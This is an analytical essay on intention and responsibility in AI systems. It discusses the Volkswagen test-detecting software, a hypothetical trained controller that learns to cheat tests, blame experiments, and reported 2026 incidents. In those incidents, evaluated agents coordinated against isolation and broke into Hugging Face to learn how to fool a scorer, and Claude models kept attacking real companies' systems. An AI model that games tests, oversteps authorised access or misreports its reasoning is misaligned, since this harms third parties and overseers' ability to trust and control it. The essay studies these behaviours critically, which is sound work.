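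In 2002, the sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer proposed a three-level scale of action. At the lowest level, something acts if it makes a difference to what happens, as a speed bump does. At the next, it could also have done something else, like a lift that can go to either of two waiting passengers first. At the highest level, people explain its behaviour by its intentions. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer apply the same levels to people and machines because they want to describe activities that involve both. For example, pilots, an autopilot and air traffic controllers may all contribute to landing an airliner.

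One worry about the highest level is that people attribute intentions to almost anything, even a printer that jams. A sociologist can answer that these attributions matter whether or not they are true, because they affect what people do. For example, a passenger who thinks the car has noticed a cyclist won't shout a warning. That is a good reason to study the attributions, but it doesn't show which ones are true.

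### Volkswagen's software

Another possibility is that the purpose of a machine's behaviour belongs to the people who made or use the machine. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio use the Volkswagen emissions scandal to defend this view in *AI, Agency and Responsibility* (2019).

In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that could detect official emissions tests. The software used signs such as the car's speed and the position of its steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on test rollers. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test but made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

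Johnson and Verdicchio distinguish causal agency from intentional agency. The software had causal agency because it changed what came out of the exhaust, but only people had intentional agency. The engineers who designed the software meant the cars to pass the tests, while the drivers meant only to get to work. Johnson and Verdicchio call the combination of designer, user and artefact *triadic agency*. We need all three to explain what happened.

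Ward and colleagues' test supports this account of the engineers. If the cars had been certain to pass anyway, the engineers would have had no reason to make the software detect tests, so they intended the misleading results. The pollution on the road was probably a foreseen side effect of saving fuel and wear. The software worked as its designers intended, and we can explain the fraud without attributing desires to the software.

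The explanation works less well if nobody designed the trick. Suppose a company trains an engine controller by trial and error, rewarding it for low emissions on the test rollers and for saving fuel on the road. The controller learns to run the emissions controls fully whenever the steering wheel is still and to cut them back otherwise. The regulators get the same misleading results, but no engineer or driver meant to mislead them.

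Johnson and Verdicchio could reply that the engineers still meant the controller to score well and chose a careless way of scoring it. That may be enough to hold the engineers responsible. But intending a high score isn't the same as intending to fool a regulator, so the engineers' intentions don't explain what the trick is for.

### Functions from training

The trick seems to be for getting low readings on the rollers, since that is why the controller has it. When the controller happened to run the emissions controls fully while the steering wheel was still, the reading was low and the reward was high, so training made it more likely to do the same again. Getting low readings is therefore the trick's function on Larry Wright's account. It is also the trick's proper function on Ruth Millikan's account, because training provides the history her account requires. So training can give a system's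 behaviour a function that no designer had in mind.

Something a trained system does has a function of this kind only if the effects of that behaviour helped to keep it. Training may change many of a network's settings at once, and some of the resulting behaviour may have no function because it is a by-product that never earned any reward.

A system's function can also differ from what it seems to be aiming at. The first CoinRun agent was rewarded for running right because that led to the coin, so given this history, the function of running right is to get coins. But the agent later ran past a coin, so its goal, if it had one, was probably to reach the end of the level. A heart has a function without aiming at anything, and the engine controller might be similar. It need not represent low readings, let alone a regulator it could intend to fool.

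In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that learning can give an internal state a function and also make what the state represents help to explain behavior. Suppose a rat learns to press a bar for food when a light comes on. A state of its brain indicates that the light is on, and comes to control the pressing because it indicates this. On Dretske's view, what the state represents then helps to explain what the rat does, as a person's beliefs explain what she does. If he was right, the controller's record of a motionless wheel might be something like a belief, even though no engineer put it there. The controller would still need something like a desire or an intention for the trick to be an intentional act.

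### Looking inside a language model

We might look for an intention inside the system. The philosopher Iwan Williams compared two kinds of representation in language models with five features that philosophers associate with intentions. He found that these representations resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways.

Research on how a model writes verse shows why someone might see a resemblance to intentional action. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". They found that the model already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending before it began the second line. When they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending with "habit". When they added a representation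 of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

This looks like a small example of what Michael Bratman says intentions do. The model represents an ending in advance, and that representation affects the words leading up to the ending. A model that chose each word only to suit the previous ones would have no such representation to suppress. The researchers intervened on the representation itself, which gives better evidence than changing the prompt would.

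But intentions, in Bratman's account, also persist and rule out conflicting plans. The couplet shows planning over a single line, but not that the model would tend to keep "rabbit" or detect a conflict with another plan. Williams reasonably calls such representations intention-like, which doesn't imply that the model has intentions in the full sense.

Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros think that language models lack something more basic. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), they assess them against three conditions for autonomous agency:

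- *Individuality*: an agent is a product of its own activity, as a living body is when it feeds and repairs itself.
- *Normativity*: an agent generates its own norms or goals.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: an agent is the source of its interaction with its surroundings, and keeps that interaction going.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. What a model writes doesn't keep the model in existence, and people supply the standards by which its answers are good or bad. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", which can take part in purposeful tasks without having a purpose of its own.

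One objection to the individuality condition is that it has little to do with intention. A woman kept alive by machines that did all her body's work could still intend to change her will. A defender might reply that she began as a living creature for whom things could go well or badly, and that nothing can matter to a language model in that way. That reply makes normativity the more important condition. But people also get many of their goals from parents and employers, so acting intentionally can't require an agent to invent all its goals. It may be enough that the agent adopts them and can give them up, which is close to Dung's requirement that an agent can endorse or revise its reasons.

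### Missing the man, or saving him by luck

If the rescue drone can act intentionally at all, it can intentionally drop its float, whether the float falls short or lands beside the man by luck in a gale. Whether the drone intentionally saved the man in the gale is a separate question.

For Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, neither drop is the drone's own intentional act. Barandiaran and Almendros would presumably agree, if the drone got its goals from its designers. On their view, the first drop fails and the second succeeds only by a standard that people supplied.

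Johnson and Verdicchio can say that a lifeguard who launched the drone was trying to save each man. The failed drop is then part of her attempt, just as a rope thrown too short would be. The lucky drop achieves her aim, but she saved the man no more intentionally than the novice marksman hit his target. If the drone had dropped the float because of a trick that nobody designed or expected, people's intentions might not explain the drop at all.

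For Dennett and List, one failure needn't count against the drone. "It was trying to save him" may still be the best explanation of why it dropped the float there. But that explanation would lose its appeal if most of the drone's floats landed nowhere near anyone. List's tests for control also help with the lucky rescue, if we apply them to the result as well as the action. The drone's goal made the difference to whether it dropped the float, but the drone didn't control whether the man lived, because with the same goal in similar weather it would nearly always have failed to save him.

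A behaviour acquired in training keeps its function however often it fails, as long as earlier successes explain why the system has it. The float that fell short was therefore still for saving the man, just as a deformed heart is still for pumping blood. Millikan also distinguishes between performing a function by accident and performing it in the way that explains why the thing exists. If the drone's earlier drops worked because it aimed well, a badly aimed drop that a gale blows back on target succeeds only by accident. But neither point makes the drop intentional, since a thing can have a function without having intentions.

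Dung's dimensions describe what a system can do, so one result hardly changes its scores. If the drone has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, it can drop the float for a reason whether or not the man lives. Repeated failure would lower its efficacy but not its ability to act for reasons. Dung doesn't give a rule for when a lucky result is intentional, so we would have to add one, such as Sosa's requirement that the success come from skill.

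Williams's approach requires us to find out what was guiding the system at the time. Language models usually choose each word partly at random from the likely candidates. Suppose a model represents "rabbit" in advance and writes a line leading up to it, but an unlikely draw produces "carrot" and spoils the rhyme. The representation was still guiding the line, so if it was an intention, the model tried to rhyme and failed. If another model represented no ending in advance and drew "rabbit" by chance, the couplet would rhyme, but not because the model had planned it. And if a model planned to end on "habit" but drew "rabbit", it would get the rhyme it was aiming for through a word it hadn't planned, much as the gunman wanted a death that a herd of pigs then caused.

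## Judging artificial agents when things go wrong

If a rescue drone misses a drowning man, people will want to know whom to blame, even if philosophers still disagree about whether the drone can act intentionally. Psychologists have started to study how people judge machines in such cases.

### Less blame for more harm

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave each of 513 Americans one of 12 versions of a short story in which "Jarvis" manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot that can make its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. In half the versions, the season is dry and many people nearby fall seriously ill. In the others, heavy rain dilutes the fertilizer and nobody gets sick.

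Participants rated Jarvis's blame from 1 to 7. What Jarvis knew mattered most, accounting for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained. Whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot accounted for about 4%.

A bad result usually increases the blame people receive, as research on outcome bias suggests. Here it increased blame for the employee and the company, but only when they didn't know about the pollution. The robot received less blame when people fell ill than when rain prevented the illness. Participants were also less inclined to say that the robot knew about the pollution if people fell ill, even when the story said it knew. Stuart and Kneer call this the *inverse outcome effect*.

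The evidence for the effect is mixed. It is fairly clear that the result affected blame differently for the robot than for the others (p < .001), and that the robot received less blame than either of them after harm. But the fall in blame for the robot was barely significant when it knew about the pollution (p = .047) and not significant when it didn't (p = .078). The fall in how much people thought the robot knew also narrowly missed significance (p = .053). With only about 43 people per version, these results need repeating.

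When participants said a robot "knows" things, they may have been speaking loosely. To check, the experimenters also asked whether Jarvis "had information" or "was aware" that the groundwater would be polluted, and offered "knew" in quotation marks. People didn't prefer the more cautious wordings for the robot.

Stuart and Kneer suggest three explanations for the inverse outcome effect:

- After real harm, people look for a human who is really responsible, so they are careful not to let the robot take the blame.
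- People blame others partly to teach them. If nothing bad happens, they want to correct the robot, but after harm they would rather correct the human behind it.
- People blame others partly to make an example of them, and unplugging one robot doesn't deter other robots.

They prefer the explanation that people look for a responsible human, but the experiment can't confirm it because its questions were only about Jarvis. They also warn that a robot that learned from people's blame might come to prefer the risks that end in harm.

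None of the standards of rationality supports this pattern. The robot that knew about the pollution made the same choice on the same information whether or not it rained, so the choice was equally rational in both cases when judged by its expected effects. The choice was worse in the dry season when judged by its actual effects, yet the robot received less blame then.

### Who caused the hack?

Other research is mixed on whether people blame machines less than humans. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) cite studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, and a health care study in which participants judged people and AI systems similarly. Their own experiments examine how people divide responsibility between a machine and the humans around it. These experiments can't test the inverse outcome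 effect because every story ends in harm.

In each story, account holders lose money because their bank accounts are hacked. Participants in Britain and the United States rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the result. In the first experiment, with 50 people, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides to do it by hacking. The system scored 80 as a cause of the loss, and the user scored 42.

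Two further experiments, each with about 160 people, varied how much the instruction specified and who gave it. These were the average ratings for blame:

| Instruction | Who gave it | Who did the hacking | Blame for giving it | Blame for hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking | Person | AI system | 87 | 47 |
| Make money by hacking | AI system | Person | 57 | 87 |
| Make money | Person | AI system | 50 | 74 |
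| Make money | AI system | Person | 26 | 94 |

When the instruction specified hacking, the person received more blame in either role. When it didn't, whoever chose to hack received more blame, but a person who chose to hack received more than an AI system that did. In another version, the system also chose its own goal, which was to get money in order to gain power. Its blame stayed at about 73, so choosing an illegal means seems to have mattered much more than choosing the goal.

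Carro and Lagnado think perceived autonomy explains much of this. A person told to hack a bank can refuse, but people may see an AI system given the same instruction as having little choice.

They then added the system's developer, who either found in testing that it could attack banks and released it anyway, or never ran the tests. People rated the developer as a major cause in both cases. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings, especially when the user had asked only for money, but hardly changed the AI system's ratings. This is some evidence against Stuart and Kneer's preferred explanation. If people excuse a machine because they are looking for a responsible human, adding the developer should have made them excuse it more.

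The user also received less blame when the story described the AI system in more detail. When the story divided the system into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, blame for a user who had asked only for money was 28, compared with 50 in the earlier experiment. The user did the same thing in both stories. If jurors react in the same way, a defendant could benefit from a more detailed description of the software.

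These stories tell participants who chose what. After a real incident, investigators have to work that out.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents were trying to do. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They describe the agents as having beliefs and motives. This is the natural way to write about the records, even if it is unclear whether the agents really have any.

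The test was ExploitGym, a set of security exercises in which each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

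The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without completing the exercises. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their flags. They set out to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and some thought that Hugging Face might hold useful information. OpenAI didn't use such a scorer, so an agent could have received full marks by just handing in its flag.

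OpenAI said in July that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning about the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scorer appeared to be the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30.

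The effects went well beyond either aim. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

The agents knew that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the attack was malicious and took no part. A few considered alerting a human, but Wijk and colleagues found none that tried. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

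### Real companies in a simulated exercise

The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were also looking for flags, but their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a company that helped run the tests.

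| Model | Effect | What it took the target to be | What it then did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Reached a company's database and took passwords or similar credentials | At first simulated, later real | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its harmful code ran on 15 real systems | Possibly real, then simulated | Continued |
| An internal research model | Broke into a company's application | At first simulated, later real | Stopped |

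Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, and wrote that publishing its code there would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which was the correct year. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that automatically examines new software. Mythos 5 didn't know this company existed. It was trying to reach a fictional company, and thought the real systems that ran its code were part of the exercise.

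In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reached external systems in January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that its environment had also been falsely described as a simulation.

Anthropic considers the three incidents it disclosed in July closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It says that models that recognised a system as real and kept going did so because they assumed the system was part of the challenge. That explanation seems too generous to Opus 4.7, which by Anthropic's own account continued in all four runs but reasoned this way in only two.

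### Were the attacks rational?

Whether Mythos 5 acted rationally depends on how sure it should have been that nothing was real. Suppose we score finding the flag at 10, harming real strangers at −1,000 and giving up at 0. If *p* is the probability that the systems are real, and we assume that the code finds the flag only in a simulation, then

EU(publish) = 10 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p

This is positive only if *p* is below about 1%. Mythos 5 seems to have been confident enough for publishing to be rational given its beliefs, but publishing probably wasn't rational given its evidence. It had been told that there was no internet access, and security tests often include realistic details. But Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised, from the lengths to which Mythos 5 had to go, that this was no longer just an exercise. The year was poor evidence of a simulation, since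 a real system would have shown the same year. Mythos 5 is therefore more like the man who mistakes petrol for gin in a garage than the one who does so in a bar.

This calculation assumes that Mythos 5 cared about avoiding harm to strangers. If it cared only about the flag, then by its own values publishing would be rational however likely the systems were to be real. Likewise, if Opus 4.7 wanted only the flag, it was rational to continue after recognising a real company. If it also wanted to avoid unauthorised harm, continuing was rational only if it believed that the company had agreed to take part.

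The agents that attacked Hugging Face had better grounds for their main mistake. The paper they had read described a check on how agents obtained their flags, and their instructions said that other approaches would fail. They were like the man who missed his train because the official timetable was wrong. For an agent with an impossible task, even a small chance of learning something useful was better than none. If passing was worth 100 and the attack raised the chance of passing from zero to 2%, the attack was worth 2, provided the agent gave no weight to the damage or the rules. But many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them, so even 2% may be too high. Judged by its actual effects, the attack failed even for the agents, because it produced little that would help them fool the scorer, and they didn't need to fool it.

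As part of a plan to fool the scorer, the attack was a sensible enough step. But the agents had adopted that plan in place of the task OpenAI gave them, which was to use the specified weakness. On Joseph Raz's view, a step is worth taking only if there is good reason to pursue the plan. The agents had no reason to fake the results of an exercise meant to measure what they could do. Mythos 5 made a different mistake, which was to assume wrongly that its act was part of an exercise.

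One agent in the OpenAI incident faced a problem like that of David Gauthier's farmer. It had promised the other agents that it would run an experiment that would probably ruin its own chance of passing, and then it tried to put the experiment off. Another agent urged it to keep its word. The first agent wrote that its gut was against this but that "continuity and fairness says go", and it appears to have gone ahead. But it also thought that its own chances were already poor and that the results would help many others, so keeping the promise may have had the best expected effects anyway.

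By R. A. Duff's test, the agents probably did not intend to harm Hugging Face, because they would not have considered the attack a failure if the company had suffered no harm. They did intend to break in, since that was their means of getting information. People might still call the harm intentional, as they did when Joshua Knobe asked them about a fictional chairman who knowingly harmed the environment.

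### Inferring aims and beliefs

All these judgments depend on what the agents wanted and believed, and we can rarely tell both from behaviour alone. Opus 4.7 may have continued because it cared only about the flag, or because it believed that the company had agreed to take part. Or training may have made it so persistent in looking for flags that its conclusions about the target didn't affect whether it continued.

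*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) illustrates the problem with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe something false, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door open. If it keeps whining in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a learned habit. Researchers can test a language model in a similar way, as Ward and colleagues did with GPT-4.

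Language models are difficult to judge for two further reasons. They readily play roles, so a model that behaves badly in a fictional scenario may only be acting out the role it thinks it has been given. Smith and colleagues also show that a prompt can seem to change what a model believes, in which case a false statement may not be a lie. Both problems apply to Anthropic's incidents, because the models' instructions gave them a fictional scenario and a false description of where they were.

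The incidents include some accidental tests of this kind. Anthropic's research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, which is good evidence that its earlier belief in a simulation had affected its actions. Opus 4.7 reached the same conclusion and carried on, so a belief that nothing was real can't explain its later actions. In the OpenAI incident, one agent directing others hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the ExploitGym targets. It seemed to lose interest in the attack when the agents found no connection, as we would expect if that hope had been its reason for taking part.

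Investigators also had the agents' *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. But a model may write down one reason and act on another. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. When the models changed their answers to match a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Smith and colleagues still think it is sound to rely on chains of thought when judging whether current models are being deceptive, though they doubt this will be enough in the future.

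The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about cheating, which is a reason to think they weren't using their chains of thought to hide their aims. A greater worry is how the investigators interpreted those chains of thought. There was far too much text for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself supplied about 5% of the agents involved. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. It also produced the figures for the 100 agents' motives, which they had no time to check carefully. OpenAI's own report is little help. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes it for quoting essentially none of the models' reasoning.

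### Judging conduct without intentions

If it is this hard to establish what an AI system intended, the law might do better not to ask. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue for this roughly as follows:

1. Many laws make people liable only if they had a certain intention or state of mind.
2. Present AI systems don't have intentions as people do.
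3. So if those laws apply unchanged, people could escape liability by having AI systems act for them.
4. The law should therefore hold AI systems to objective standards of conduct, and hold the people and companies behind them responsible for meeting those standards.

An objective standard might require reasonable care, or make a company pay for any harm its system causes, however careful the company was. The law could also presume that an agent intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what it does. That presumption comes close to judging an act by the effects that the evidence gave reason to expect, and it works even for an agent with no mind. Philosophers who think some AI systems may have intentions would reject the second premise, but the proposal could stand without it, because the law would face much the same gap if AI systems had intentions that nobody could prove.

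Ayres and Balkin apply their argument to defamation. In the United States, a public figure who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. This rule protects people who might otherwise be afraid to discuss public affairs, but a program has no such fear. Ayres and Balkin would treat a program that produces false accusations more like a defective product, and ask whether the companies behind it took reasonable steps to reduce the risk.

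Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused him of embezzlement. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds, including that Walters had shown neither negligence nor the state of mind that the rule for public figures requires. So a victim can lose even under an objective standard like negligence. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

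Objective standards suit Anthropic's incidents well. Anthropic says that it and its partner could have checked more carefully for internet access and monitored the tests as they ran. A court would not need to know what Claude believed to decide whether reasonable care required these steps.

They work less well where intention is part of what makes an act wrong. American law forbids *spoofing*, which means offering to buy or sell something while intending to cancel the offer before anyone accepts it. Spoofers do this to give other traders a false impression of demand. Honest traders also cancel many offers because prices change, so two trading programs could cancel the same share of their offers, one to keep up with prices and the other to mislead. Presuming that each program intends the foreseeable consequences wouldn't distinguish them, since both can expect to cancel most of their offers.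 A better test would be whether a program would still make the offers if other traders couldn't see them, which is close to how Ward and colleagues test for intention.

The developers' intentions may not help either, because the program might learn spoofing by trial and error, like the imagined engine controller that learned to cheat emissions tests. Ayres and Balkin could still ask whether the developers took reasonable care to prevent spoofing. But to prevent it, the developers would need to recognize it, which they can't do without asking what the offers are for.

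Models' intentions, or something like them, also matter when a company decides which one to release. The research model and Opus 4.7 both broke into real systems because of the same kind of misconfiguration, so a standard of reasonable care might treat Anthropic the same way in both cases. But a model that stops when it realises its target is real is safer to release than one that carries on.
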